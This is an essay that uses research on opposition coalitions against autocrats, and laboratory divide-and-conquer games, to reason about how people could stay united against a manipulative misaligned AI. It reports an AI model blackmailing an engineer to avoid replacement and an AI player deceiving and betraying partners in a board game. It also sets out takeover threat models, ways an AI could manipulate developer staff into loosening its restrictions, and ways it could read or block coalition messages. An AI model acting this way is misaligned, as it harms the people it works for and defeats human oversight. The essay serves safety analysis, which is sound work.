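# Lessons from opposition coalitions against autocrats for human unity against a manipulative AI

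## What is an opposition coalition, and what has it to do with AI?

An opposition coalition is a group of rival parties or movements that agree, before a contest, to act together against the ruler. The members need not like each other or agree on how to govern the country afterwards. *Opposing Power* (Ong, 2022) gives the example of a coalition in Yemen whose two largest partners were Islamists and socialists, and whose joint programme of 2005 did not mention Islamic law. Such partners stay together because they believe that none of them can remove the ruler alone.

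Political scientists study these coalitions because autocrats often survive without majority support. Their opponents outnumber them but fail to act together, sometimes because of vanity or bad luck, and often because the ruler has divided them. If an AI system came to pursue goals that people did not want, and people could stop it only by acting together, it would also gain from keeping them divided. Oppositions that overcame an autocrat's efforts to divide them might therefore offer lessons, though it is unclear how much of what worked for them would work against an AI.

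### Why the ruler can lose

An electoral autocracy, the most common type of regime in the world, holds multiparty elections but tilts them so that the ruler normally wins. *Democracy Report 2026*, the V-Dem Institute's yearly survey (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), counted 92 autocracies at the end of 2025. Of these, 35 were closed autocracies, which hold no multiparty elections for the executive. The other 57 were electoral autocracies, including Russia, Türkiye, Singapore and Uganda, and 46% of the world's people lived in them.

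In *Competitive Authoritarianism*, Levitsky and Way (2010) call these tilted elections "real but unfair". They describe courts full of loyalists, television stations that take instructions from the president's office, and huge disparities in money. Mexico's ruling party admitted to spending 13 times as much as its two main rivals combined in the 1994 election. The book covers only the more competitive regimes, where the opposition has some chance of winning. In others, such as Egypt after the Cold War, nobody expected the vote to decide who governed, and lessons from successful coalitions probably apply less well there.

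*The Dictator's Dilemma at the Ballot Box* (Higashijima, 2022) explains why a ruler with this much control would still risk an election. A big win is evidence of public support. The returns also show where that support is thin and which members of the ruling elite are failing to deliver it, and opposition parties may split over whether to take part. But these gains depend on people believing the figures. Heavy rigging secures a big win but makes it worthless as evidence, so a ruler who wants a believable result has to rig lightly and risk a weak one. Rulers who can win voters over with public money face less of a dilemma, but many cannot.

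The choice becomes urgent when the opposition is ahead. The ruler must then either steal the election openly and face isolation abroad and conflict at home, or let the election proceed and perhaps lose. Levitsky and Way trace several crises to this choice, including those in Serbia in 2000 and Ukraine in 2004.

A coalition tries to bring the ruler to that point in two ways, according to Ong. First, the partners agree on who will stand where, so that votes against the ruler are not split. Second, they campaign jointly, under a common name or programme or with a list of future ministers, so that one party's supporters will turn out for another party's candidate. Ong cites a count in which oppositions that formed alliances were more than twice as likely to win as those that did not. Some of that gap must reflect timing, since parties also tend to unite when the ruler already looks weak.

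### Divide and rule

Divide and rule means keeping power by giving opponents reasons not to act together. Posner, Spier and Vermeule (2009) describe its most general form in *Divide and Conquer*. A group's members would do better by cooperating, but an outsider would lose if they did. The outsider can sabotage their communications, bribe some of them to stay out, or penalise them for joining in.

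Some divisions within an opposition arise without bribes or penalties. A dominant party usually occupies the political centre, which leaves its opponents on either side, far from each other. Mexico's ruling party had a conservative rival and a left-wing rival, and each disliked the other's programme as well as the government's. Rulers then widen such divisions with two main tools.

Co-optation is winning over some opponents with offices, money or favours. Arriola, DeVaro and Meng (2021), in *Democratic Subversion*, studied presidential elections in 35 African countries between 1990 and 2016. Appointing an opposition politician to the cabinet was associated with at least two more candidates in the next election. The study also found that weaker presidents make such appointments more often, so the president's weakness may itself have attracted some of the extra candidates.

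Cameroon is a strong example of the pattern. Paul Biya won the 1992 election with only 40% of the vote, appointed eight opposition members to the cabinet, and kept making such appointments after later elections. The number of opposition candidates rose from five in 1992 to 22 in 2011, when the median one won less than 1% of the vote. In Arriola and colleagues' interpretation, the politicians Biya appointed contributed less to this division than those still hoping for an appointment. Once a president is known for rewarding opponents, each of the others has a reason to run alone, show they can win a few votes, and wait for an offer.

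Selective repression is punishing some opponents and sparing others, so that their interests diverge. It often takes the form of tax cases or libel suits, which may be legally correct even though the choice of whom to pursue is biased. Ong describes how the Ugandan authorities arrested Bobi Wine, a pop star and member of parliament who meant to run against President Yoweri Museveni, and how Thanathorn Juangroongruangkit lost his seat in Thailand's parliament over election funding rules after his new party had come third. Rulers have good reason to target individuals, because indiscriminate violence breeds resentment everywhere, whereas one arrest can remove the person everyone else might have rallied behind. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, listed the exclusion of opposition candidates among the familiar ways African incumbents had clung to power over the previous year.

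An invented example shows how the two tools combine. Out of every hundred voters, 40 back the ruler, 24 the City Party, 20 the Coast Party and 16 the Farmers' Party. The candidate with the most votes wins, so the three parties together would win by 60 to 40. If the ruler offers the Farmers' leader the ministry of agriculture and the Farmers run alone, City and Coast still win by 44 to 40. Suppose the ruler instead leaves the Farmers alone and has a court ban the City Party over its accounts. If half of City's voters stay home and the other half vote for the rest of the coalition, Farmers and Coast win by 48 to 40. But if the ruler does both, Coast has only its own 20 voters and 12 of City's, and the ruler wins with the same 40 voters as before and no forged ballots.

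The damage also continues after the votes are counted, even though all three parties would still prefer a different ruler. The Farmers' leader now has a ministry and could lose it. City's leaders have nothing left to lose and want to boycott the next election. Coast's leaders wonder whether they will get a summons or an offer first.

Both tools have drawbacks for the autocrat. Giving an opponent a cabinet post denies it to a loyalist, and it can turn a minor rival into a serious one. Abdoulaye Wade served in the cabinet of Senegal's President Abdou Diouf before defeating him in the 2000 election.

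### Coordination problems and common knowledge

Even without bribes and bans, an opposition could still fail because of a coordination problem. This is a situation in which each person's best choice depends on what the others will do, so people who would gladly act together may not act at all. *Self-Enforcing Democracy* (Fearon, 2006) models citizens who can always rebel but can unseat the ruler only if enough of them do. Each has a private impression of how badly the government is performing and must guess what the rest have concluded. The same people with the same grievances may all rebel if they expect the others to, or all stay home if they don't, and in both cases each has chosen sensibly given what the others did.

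This differs from free-riding, in which people stay at home because they expect others to succeed without them. In Shadmehr's model of protest, free-riding dominates when a movement's demands are modest, so the prospect of a large turnout keeps people at home. When the movement wants to topple the regime, coordination dominates and the same prospect brings people out. Leaders can also struggle to unite, and *Brook no compromise* (Yao, 2025) looks at factions that need a united front but may not form one because they use hardball tactics to block outcomes they dislike.

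To solve a coordination problem, people need common knowledge, which means something that everyone knows, that everyone knows the others know, and so on without end. *Common Knowledge*, a post on the blog Melting Asphalt, gives the example of North Korea. Every citizen there may know from experience that the regime is terrible, but this would still not be common knowledge, because nobody could be sure that the others knew it.

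David Hume argued in 1740 that people cannot coordinate unless they all know what behaviour to expect from one another, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge*. Michael Chwe's book *Rational Ritual* (2001) applied this idea to ceremonies and rallies. *From Weddings to Football, the Value of Communal Activities* quotes Chwe as saying that a public ritual is also about "letting audience members know what other audience members know". People who hear a leaflet read out in a square learn the same facts as people who read it at home, but they also see each other listening. A ruler can survive widespread hatred as long as people keep it private.

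### From an autocrat to an AI

A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its developers and users do not want. It may act against people simply because they stand in its way, without bearing them any ill will. Manipulation means influencing what people believe or do by deceiving them, pressuring them or exploiting their weaknesses instead of giving them honest reasons. In an AI takeover, an AI system or a group of them would gain control that people could not reverse.

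An autocrat can be the outsider in Posner and colleagues' account, but the account requires only that the group's members could thwart the outsider together. The outsider need not be a president, nor the group a set of political parties. A misaligned AI might be in the outsider's position for a time, if it were strong enough to exploit people's divisions but not yet strong enough to ignore people.

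The analogy is far from perfect. An AI has no constitutional duty to hold elections. An opposition that loses an election can usually fight the next one, but people who lose to an AI takeover by definition get no second try, so their coalition would have to work before the AI was in power. The comparison is also largely untested, since the evidence on coalitions comes from contests among humans and any lesson for AI is an inference from it.

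Five conditions that helped oppositions are worth examining with AI in mind:

- A focal election. An election is a focal event, a public moment at which people expect one another to act, and so can act together.
- A shared way of counting. Where nobody trusts the official result, opponents can run a parallel count, an independent tally of results from polling stations, and use it to check the official one.
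- Elite defection, a move to the other side by people on whom the ruler depends, such as generals or ministers.
- A compromise leader, whom all members of the coalition can accept, though few would have chosen that person first.
- Preparation for wedges. A wedge is an issue, offer or rumour that sets members of a coalition against each other, and partners who expect one can settle in advance how they will respond.

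According to Ong, the fall of Ferdinand Marcos in the Philippines in February 1986 involved a presidential election, outside observers whose figures contradicted the official ones, an army that changed sides, and two opposition leaders who agreed on a joint ticket an hour before the deadline.

Three questions determine whether a condition is useful against an AI. The first is what it did against autocrats, and how good the evidence is that it made the difference. The second is what its counterpart against an AI would be, since there may be no election day and no general to win over. The third is whether an AI could pre-empt the condition by removing it before people try to use it. Autocrats already do some of this. In Singapore, the election commission, which answers only to the prime minister's office, redraws the constituencies before every election, so opposition parties that had agreed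 who should stand where have to bargain again.

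## Would a misaligned AI need to divide people, and could it?

Keeping people divided helps an AI only if they could stop it by acting together. In a common picture of AI takeover, an AI starts out in a laboratory with no army and hardly any money, so it must become stronger than everyone else combined before it can take control, and by then people couldn't stop it even if they united.

### Small forces with local allies

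In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo used three conquests from the early 1500s to argue that a small force can win well before that point. In April 1519 Hernán Cortés landed in Yucatán with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, aiming to conquer the Aztec empire and its several million people. He fought some of the peoples along the way and allied with others who resented Aztec rule. In the capital, Tenochtitlan, the Spaniards took the emperor hostage, but the city rose against them in 1520 and they fled with heavy losses to Tlaxcala, whose people were already considering rebellion. For the final assault in May 1521, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztecs. The Spaniards later broke their treaties with these allies and ruled them as well.

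Francisco Pizarro entered the larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, seized the emperor at a meeting under a promise of peace, and took the city of Cuzco in alliance with some of the Inca generals. The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand European soldiers, had taken strategic ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513, again with local help. All three commanders had better equipment than their opponents in some respects, but Kokotajlo doubts that equipment was enough. If Cortés had armed and trained 500 local warriors and then gone home, those warriors would probably not have conquered Mexico. Kokotajlo guesses that the Europeans were also better at strategy and diplomacy, because they had practised on earlier conquests and the locals had never met anything like them.

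A few months later, in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo called military takeover "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". The conqueror does not have to beat all rivals at once, because each victory brings allies for the next battle. An AI takeover might therefore begin as a conflict among people in which one side has AI advisers, and end with those advisers in charge of the winning side.

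The obvious objection is that two of the three empires were already in trouble. Smallpox swept through Mexico during the war, and Pizarro arrived during an epidemic and a civil war. When readers pressed the point about disease, Kokotajlo conceded that the lesson might hold only in times of chaos and disruption. After reading three long histories, Kokotajlo withdrew the concession in a second note but gave no reasons there.

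There is a fair case for withdrawing it. Smallpox killed people on all sides and does not explain why tens of thousands of locals fought for Cortés. Afonso had no plague or civil war to help him. But he wanted ports and never tried to rule the empires behind them, so the one example without disease is also the least like a takeover. There is also a selection problem. When asked about conquistadors who failed, Kokotajlo mentioned perhaps a dozen expeditions that wandered the Americas and starved, and said that Cortés and Pizarro had nearly done the same.

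Historians support the part of the argument about allies. Matthew Restall's book *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003) describes the search for native allies as a routine part of Spanish conquest throughout the Americas. When the Inca ruler Manco besieged Cuzco in 1536, Pizarro's forces would probably have perished without their Andean allies, who grew from under 1,000 to over 4,000 as two of Manco's brothers changed sides. In highland Guatemala, the two main Maya groups had each sent ambassadors to Mexico City before the Spaniards arrived in 1524, and the Spaniards then used the two groups against each other for the rest of the decade. In Yucatán, the Spaniards looked for a similar rivalry but found only small dynasties that made unreliable partners, and they never controlled the whole peninsula.

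The Guatemalan case suggests that a newcomer may not have to create the divisions it uses, because rivals seek its help. Competing companies and governments might likewise turn to a capable AI for an advantage, although this is an inference from a very different setting. The allies also had sensible motives. Tlaxcala had good reasons to want the Aztecs gone, and it kept a favoured status under Spanish rule.

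### Three cases of relative strength

A united Mexico could have driven out 500 men. Whether united people could stop an AI depends on how strong it is, and there are three cases to distinguish.

In the easiest case, the AI is so weak that any one of several actors, such as its developer or a large government, could stop it alone. Only one of them has to notice the danger and decide to act, so people don't need a coalition, and the AI would gain little from setting countries against each other. It could still gain from divisions inside the company that runs it, if they kept the company from acting.

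At the other extreme, the AI is so strong that human unity is useless. Holden Karnofsky argues on his blog, Cold Takes, that this could happen even if AIs were no cleverer than people. Training an AI system takes far more computing power than running it. He estimates that whoever trained the first system with human-level abilities could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies of it for a year, equal to 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money and rent more computers, and their number could reach billions. If they worked together against people, they could defeat the combined forces of the world. Even if many companies and governments had their own AIs, that would not help, since those AIs might join in.

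Between these extremes, no single actor could stop the AI, but enough of them together could. Posner and colleagues' account of divide and rule applies only in this middle range.

### When would an attempt look worthwhile to an AI?

An AI that is able to try for power may still lack a good reason to. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025), treats an AI's decision as a choice between its best plan for seizing power and its best alternative. His earlier essay, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, lists five factors that determine the choice: how satisfied the AI is with the alternative, how much it would value being in control, how much it dislikes what it would have to do to gain control, how likely the attempt is to succeed, and how bad failure would be.

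A simple formula brings them together. Let *B* be the value the AI places on its best alternative, *S* the value of success after subtracting whatever it dislikes doing to get there, *F* the value of a failed attempt, and *p* the chance of success. If success is worth more to the AI than failure, the attempt is worthwhile when

*pS* + (1 − *p*)*F* > *B*, or equivalently *p* > (*B* − *F*) / (*S* − *F*).

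Suppose, for illustration, that the AI values success at 100, the alternative at 60 and failure at 0. It would then move against people only if its chance of success were above 60%. If that chance were 30% against united people and 70% against divided ones, it would move only against the divided ones. If it also disliked the lying involved enough to lower the value of success to 80, it would need a chance above 75%, and even divided people would be safe for the time being. A more satisfying alternative has a similar effect. If the alternative were worth 90 and success 100, the AI would need a chance above 90%.

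Carlsmith observes that the classic arguments about AI risk skip most of this. They assume a superintelligent AI, one far beyond human ability in every field, that could take over easily and in many ways. Its chance of success is close to 100%, so the consequences of failure hardly matter, and it can choose a route that avoids anything it dislikes. Almost any such AI that saw some use for more power would try to take over. In the middle band, by contrast, all five factors count, and how united people are directly affects at least one of them.

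The AI's decision to act would depend partly on its own estimate of its chances. If people would unite but look as though they won't, they might still have to fight off an attempt that visible unity would have prevented.

### How long could the middle band last?

The classic arguments imply that the band is short or missing. If AI abilities rise very quickly, the first superintelligent system might go from being under its developer's control to being stronger than everyone else before a coalition could form. Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" that such a system would have what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for complete world domination.

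But Carlsmith does not think this is the obvious outcome. By the time the first superintelligence arrived, many somewhat weaker AIs would already exist, some improving computer security or helping to watch over the newer system, and other developers would probably be close behind. Carlsmith thinks the world is more likely to enter a broader condition, "global vulnerability", in which people stay in charge only because AIs choose not to seek power or because active efforts to restrict them succeed. This includes cases where no AI could take over alone but several could together. In those cases, much would depend on whether rival AIs sided with people.

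Kokotajlo also expects that an AI could attempt a takeover without overwhelming strength. In a world full of AIs that people mostly control, one that was better than the rest, but not hugely so, might succeed as the conquistadors did. Such an AI would fall in the middle band.

Even the argument that AI could defeat everyone combined includes such a period. Cold Takes acknowledges that if the threat became obvious early on, people could attack or shut down the few sites that held most of the servers. The AIs in its scenario therefore behave well, acquire property and human allies, and wait until they can act together. Once they had a base with enough destructive power and human allies, people might hesitate to attack it. By then it would be clear that the AIs were seeking autonomy and resources, but the full scale of the threat could still be uncertain. The blog compares the AIs to a population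 that avoids isolated, doomed attacks until it sees a chance to revolt together. The AIs face the same coordination problem as an opposition, and they benefit as long as the people who would have to stop them lack common knowledge of how serious the threat is.

So there is good reason to expect a middle band, but very little evidence about its length. Its upper edge depends partly on people, because people who can act together can stop a stronger AI than people who can't. The time it takes to cross the band depends on the speed of AI progress. Even a wide range of ability could be crossed in a few weeks, which would leave little time to negotiate.

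### Changing one person's mind

The middle band is dangerous only if an AI can divide people. Most of the evidence on this is about the narrower question of whether a chatbot can change one person's opinion.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments, in which 76,977 adults in the UK talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation of about nine minutes, in which the model argued for a set position. On average across conditions, the conversation moved them 9.4 points further towards the model's position than people who had no such conversation. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by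 15.9 points, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5.

A month after one of the experiments, 36 to 42% of the persuasive effect remained, so a ten-point shift would have shrunk to about four points. The most persuasive models relied on packing their replies with claims that a reader could in principle check. In the most persuasive conditions, nearly 30% of those claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

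Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average. In these experiments, the model had a fixed position and used information about the person to argue for it better. The experiments didn't test whether an AI could divide people by choosing a different position for each group and telling each what it wants to hear.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven newer models with campaign advertising on two American issues, using 19,145 participants. Support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower, in-state rate of college tuition was about 20 percentage points higher than in a comparison group after a chatbot argued for it, and 13.5 points higher after a campaign video. These are differences in the share of people who agree, so they cannot be compared directly with Hackenburg and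 colleagues' average shifts along a scale. The comparison was also rather uneven, because the video lasted 30 to 60 seconds and the typical chat had seven turns. The researchers measured opinions immediately afterwards, so it is unclear how much of the change lasted.

In Chen and colleagues' second experiment, the chatbots always argued against the participant's existing view. All four models changed minds in both directions, with average effects of about 12 to 19 points, though they were more persuasive when arguing for the two policies than against them. Persuasion of this kind would bring supporters and opponents closer together. A chatbot trying to divide them would instead harden the views they already had. Chen and colleagues leave the effect on polarisation to future work.

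*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on whether AI can harden people's views. It reports nine studies run at Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants either talked to the company's Gemini 3 Pro model or read one-sided arguments on cards. On public policy, the model did better than the cards at strengthening views people already leaned towards, reversing views, and getting people to agree to sign a petition. It had no clear advantage in getting them to donate money.

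The researchers also varied the instructions. The model used manipulative techniques in 30.3% of its replies when told to use them, and in 8.8% when given only a hidden goal. Maligning outsiders was among the most common techniques in both cases, along with appeals to fear and guilt. Yet on public policy, the model was no more effective when told to manipulate than when given only the hidden goal. If that holds more widely, the crudest ways of stirring up hostility may not be the most worrying. But it may not hold everywhere, because results in India differed from those in the UK and the US in 22 of 24 comparisons.

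All three sets of experiments measure what people think about an issue, or what they will do about it on their own. A coalition depends more on what its members expect of each other, as in Fearon's model of rebellion. A chatbot could keep someone from acting by persuading them that nobody else will, without changing their opinion of an AI's conduct. None of the experiments measured this effect. Their participants also had no partners to confer with, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt whether people would sit through long political arguments with a chatbot outside a survey.

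### Manipulating the developer's staff

An AI would not need to persuade the public if it could influence the few people who can switch it off. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues, 2025) considers a misaligned system that its developer uses internally, for research or coding, before releasing it. Such a system would talk to employees in many roles every day. Some of them could loosen its restrictions, and a few could copy it to computers outside the company's control.

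The paper sorts the methods open to such a system into incentives, persuasion and deception. Incentives can be rewards or threats, similar to an autocrat's co-optation and selective repression. Persuasion and deception may work more slowly. A system that had earned trust through useful work could gradually win over employees, who would argue for giving it more freedom in the sincere belief that they were helping to make AI safer. Their colleagues might disagree, leaving the company's staff divided over whether there was anything to stop. If the system escaped as a result, its developer could no longer stop it alone, and the problem would move from the easiest of the three cases towards the middle band.

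Some behaviour of existing models points in this direction. In a simulated test by its developer, Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an engineer in 84% of scenarios in which it faced replacement. Dassanayake and colleagues also cite an experiment by Williams and colleagues (2025), in which models trained to please users learned to manipulate vulnerable users while behaving properly with everyone else. An AI trying to divide people would need a stronger form of this ability to treat people differently according to their weaknesses.

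Dassanayake and colleagues nevertheless thought it unlikely that the models of the time could carry out an advanced attack. They noted that tests with human participants had covered only simple settings, and that researchers had yet to test whether a model could manipulate people into, for example, disabling its oversight. Their judgement is more than a year old and much stronger models have followed, so it gives little reassurance about current ones. They also predicted that manipulation would probably succeed against a company without special defences, but they inferred this from trends and it too remains untested.

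### Splitting a group

Studies with several parties are more relevant to this question, but there are few of them. *Choose Your Agent* (2026), which examines how people use AI help in bargaining, notes that most research on people and AI pairs one person with one system. Adding parties changes the problem because what one party does alters the others' options.

The closest example of divide and rule comes from a game. In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a simplified version of the board game *Risk*, in which four players compete for territory and each has a secret objective. Players can negotiate privately in pairs, but their agreements aren't binding. In 82 games between one person and three AIs, the people won 41.5%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro won 44.6% from the same starting positions, so the best AI was about as good as the human players, who were students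 and staff at a university.

AI players won more often when they could negotiate privately. A mixed group of them won 22.2% of games under the normal rules. A player's win rate fell to 12.3% when the researchers barred it from negotiating, and to 16.7% when they told it to deal with only one opponent. It rose to 32.7% when they told the player to deceive where necessary. In one game, an AI playing Yellow allied with both Blue and Green, then talked Blue into attacking Green. Blue later betrayed Yellow, which pretended to forgive, accepted Blue's support for several more turns, then turned on Blue and won.

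Yellow's game shows that a current AI can play two partners off against each other without special training. It does not show how often this works, since O'Neill and colleagues present it as an illustration and did not count such cases. The other players also had weak reasons to stick together, because only one of the four could win. Members of a coalition against an AI would share an interest in stopping it.

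*Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) looks at pairs of AI agents that have to agree on a meeting time. Without any pressure, the agent with a strong preference nearly always gave way a little, and the two settled on a time that suited both. When it tried persuasion, it gave way in only 19 to 38% of runs, and when it tried coercion, in only 1 to 3%. In all 2,062 runs that ended without a meeting, this agent had held out to the end. An outsider that wants others to disagree would succeed if they deadlocked, so a test that scores only the deals an AI obtains could miss an ability to divide people. But these deadlocks were between the agent applying the pressure and its target, and an AI that divided people would have to produce one between two of its targets.

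Other researchers have put AI agents inside groups of people. In *The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), people worked in groups of three where one or two members might secretly be AIs, either supportive or contrarian. The researchers compared each person's solo performance on the task before and after the discussion. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), 127 people had to agree on descriptions of abstract figures. The share of AI agents in a group ranged from none to three quarters, and in some groups the agents were especially willing to adopt other members' descriptions or especially persistent with their own. Both designs could reveal whether AI members change how a group works together, but neither task gives people an opponent to resist or an agreement that an AI could try to break.

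A few changes to O'Neill and colleagues' game would make it a more direct test. Three human players would win or lose together against one AI. They would make a pact before play began, and the AI could then talk to each of them alone.

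## Why do people who share a threat fail to resist it together?

Economists have for years run a simpler contest of this kind in the laboratory, with a person in place of the AI. They use a game that the political scientist Barry Weingast described in the 1990s to explain how rulers can keep taking from people who could stop them. The game has one leader and two subjects, who can defeat the leader only if both resist.

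### Weingast's game

*Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (Cason and Mui, 2012) assigns points to each outcome for a leader and two subjects, A and B. If the leader takes nothing, the leader earns 6 points and each subject earns 8. When the leader takes from a subject, that subject loses 6 points but the leader gains only 3, because half is wasted. Taking from both therefore leaves the leader with 12 and each subject with 2. A leader who takes only from A can give B one of the 3 points gained, which leaves the leader with 8, A with 2 and B with 9.

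The subjects then decide at the same time whether to resist. A subject who resists loses a point whether or not it works. If both resist, the leader gets nothing and each subject ends with 7 points.

Suppose the leader takes from both subjects. Each gets 7 by resisting alongside the other, 2 by giving in, and 1 by resisting alone. Each wants to resist as long as the other does, so this is an ordinary coordination problem, and they might solve it by talking briefly.

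If the leader takes only from A, the subjects face a different problem. B has 9 points if it stays out, but would have 7 after helping A to win, or 8 after resisting while A gave in. B therefore does better by staying out whatever A does. A can predict this, and resisting alone would cut A's points from 2 to 1, so A gives in. A promise from B to help doesn't solve the problem, because B would gain by breaking it. The leader earns 4 points less than by robbing both subjects, but no longer has to fear that they will unite.

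Weingast's solution was to repeat the game indefinitely. Each subject helps the other only if the other has always helped before. If B stays out once, A will never help B again, and from then on the leader can take from both. By staying out, B gains 2 points now (9 instead of 7) but loses 6 points in every later round (2 instead of 8). With these numbers, B will help A if a point in the next round is worth more than a quarter of a point today, and a leader who expects B to help takes nothing.

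Repetition lets subjects reward each other for helping, but it also lets a leader who remembers past rounds punish the first favoured subject who breaks ranks. Weingast's analysis did not allow for this. Cason and Mui describe a leader who responds to B's help for A by taking from B in the next round and giving A the extra point. B then needs A's help in return, but the extra point gives A a reason to refuse.

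### What happened when people played it

Cason and Mui analysed the choices of 522 people, most of whom they recruited for this study from students at Purdue University in the United States and Monash University in Australia. Everyone played for money, usually for about 50 rounds, and leaders kept that role throughout. The instructions used neutral terms and didn't mention leaders or resistance.

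Some participants met new partners in every round. Others kept the same partners for eight rounds, for all 50 rounds, or until an eight-sided die came up 8. In half of these conditions, after the leader chose, the two subjects could each send one private, non-binding message to the other saying whether they intended to resist. The table gives the results after the first 20 rounds.

| Partners | Leader took from someone, no messages | Leader took from someone, messages | Both resisted an attempt to divide them, no messages | Both resisted an attempt to divide them, messages |
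|---|---|---|---|---|
| New every round | 92.5% | 75.3% | 7.1% | 14.8% |
| Same for 8 rounds | 79.8% | 60.1% | 8.4% | 16.0% |
| Same until the die ended it | 87.9% | 53.2% | 9.5% | 26.9% |
| Same for 50 rounds | 67.4% | 44.3% | 14.0% | 22.4% |

Repetition alone did little to reduce taking, and the reduction was clear only among people who stayed together for all 50 rounds. In games that ended by a die roll, which come closest to Weingast's indefinite repetition, the reduction was small enough to be due to chance.

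The leaders quickly learned to target one subject at a time. Nearly half of all attempts to take from both subjects came in the first ten rounds, and 69% of those early attempts met joint resistance. After that, leaders targeted only one subject in more than 95% of their attempts. Targeting one subject earns the leader 8 points if it works and nothing if it fails, compared with 6 for leaving both alone. A leader who thinks only about the current round therefore does better on average by targeting one subject whenever the chance of joint resistance is below 25%. Without messages, the average chance was well below that in all four arrangements.

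Leaders also punished favoured subjects who helped. In 13 of the eight-round games where the leader took something in at least six rounds, the leader's first attempt at division met joint resistance. In ten of those 13, the leader then targeted the favoured subject who had helped. To test whether fear of this deterred people from resisting, Cason and Mui ran another eight-round version in which the subjects' labels changed at random each round, so the leader could see that a favoured subject had resisted but not which of the two it was. Joint resistance rose from 8.4% to 24.8%, even though the subjects could not exchange messages. Allowing messages in the eight-round game had raised it only to 16.0%.

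Where messages were allowed, the favoured subject's message mattered most. Across all four arrangements, both subjects resisted in 59% of cases when both had said they would, and in 19% when only the favoured subject had. When only the victim had, which was the most common case, both resisted in 25 of 1,107 cases (about 2%). When neither had, they never resisted together. The messages can't explain all of this pattern, because favoured subjects who announced resistance were probably more willing to resist in the first place.

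Cason and Mui also explain the effect of messages this way. A favoured subject who cared only about money would never resist, but some people will accept slightly lower earnings to see an unfair leader fail. Messages help these people find out whether others will resist with them. If this explanation is right, an opposition needs enough people who will resist a ruler who treats them well, even though resisting is against their own interest.

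People are much more likely to resist together when they can hold a conversation than when they can only signal yes or no. In *Rich Communication, Social Motivations, and Coordinated Resistance against Divide-and-Conquer*, Cason and Mui (2015) let subjects write whatever they liked. These subjects resisted together successfully 58% of the time, compared with 15% when they could send only restricted messages. Both groups could communicate, so the difference shows the value of conversation over a bare signal. Being free to choose their words contributed more to the increase than having several chances to state an intention. At the 58% rate, a leader who tried to divide the subjects would expect to earn only about 3.4 points and would do better to leave them alone.

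The two sides used the conversation differently. Victims started writing sooner and wrote more vigorously, while favoured subjects more often proposed giving in.

Real coalitions are usually made up of parties, companies or governments, which might behave differently from individuals. Cason and Mui (2015), in *Individual versus Group Play in the Repeated Coordinated Resistance Game*, had groups make each decision and found the same rates of resistance and of divide and rule as among individuals. Communication helped the groups as well. But all of these participants were playing for small sums against other people, and they faced no threat as frightening as a secret police and no offer as tempting as a post in government.

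### When the leader can read the messages

In the repeated games, leaders knew that their subjects were exchanging messages but could not read them. An earlier, unrepeated version of the experiment also tested messages that the leader could read. Subjects wrote different things in those messages, and leaders used them to choose a target.

An AI might be able to read much more of its opponents' messages than any autocrat could. Autocrats need informers and censors, who can follow only a small part of what people write. Members of a coalition against an AI might use AI systems to draft, translate, summarise and deliver their messages, and those systems could include the AI they wanted to stop or a copy of it. The rest of this argument is an inference from the experiments, none of which involved an AI.

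The favoured party's intention best predicted whether resistance succeeded, so it would be the most useful thing for an AI to know. A company that the AI had treated well might tell its partners in confidence that it would still join them in resisting it. If the AI read this message, it would know whom to win over or punish, and it could act against the coalition before the company had done anything. The leaders who could not read messages had to wait until somebody resisted.

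People who suspected that an AI was reading their messages might stop writing candidly. Even if they were wrong, this could harm a coalition by discouraging promises of help, since victims rarely got help from a favoured subject who had not promised it.

An AI that carried the messages would have even more influence than one that only read them. If it blocked a promise of help, the victim would reasonably conclude that nobody was coming.

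A coalition would gain from keeping its negotiations private until all its members have committed, and then letting the AI see that they are united. Visible unity may deter an AI, as the previous section suggested, just as a leader who saw firm commitments from both subjects would have a good reason to take nothing. But members do not all commit at the same moment, and until they have, an AI that reads their messages can see who is wavering and who is holding the others together.

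Two subjects can coordinate in one private conversation, but thousands of people need something more public to give them common knowledge, and the AI can follow whatever is public. The version of the experiment with changing labels suggests a partial remedy. It hid who had resisted but left the resistance itself visible, and this nearly tripled resistance.

### Is a united movement always stronger?

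In his game, Weingast assumes that only full unity works. Park and Tegmark (2023) use a different model in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* to study how much unity helps. They are physicists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and among the few to apply divide and rule directly to AI. The opponent in their model is human rather than an AI. What they call the AI replacement movement consists of the companies and other people working to let AI take over human jobs without restriction. It faces a "pro-human movement" that wants AI to assist workers rather than replace them.

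The pro-human movement consists of *m* equal parts and its opponent of *n* equal parts. The opponent is *s* times as strong overall. They fight a series of battles, each between one part from each side. The movement wins the conflict once its victories outnumber its defeats by *n*, and loses once its defeats outnumber its victories by *m*.

The chance of winning a battle depends on the relative strength of the two parts that fight it. Let *r* = *sm*/*n*, which is how many times stronger an opposing part is than one of the movement's own. The movement wins each battle with probability 1/(1 + *r*), and its chance of winning the conflict is

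(1 − *r*^*m*) / (1 − *r*^(*m*+*n*)),

or *m*/(*m* + *n*) if *r* is exactly 1.

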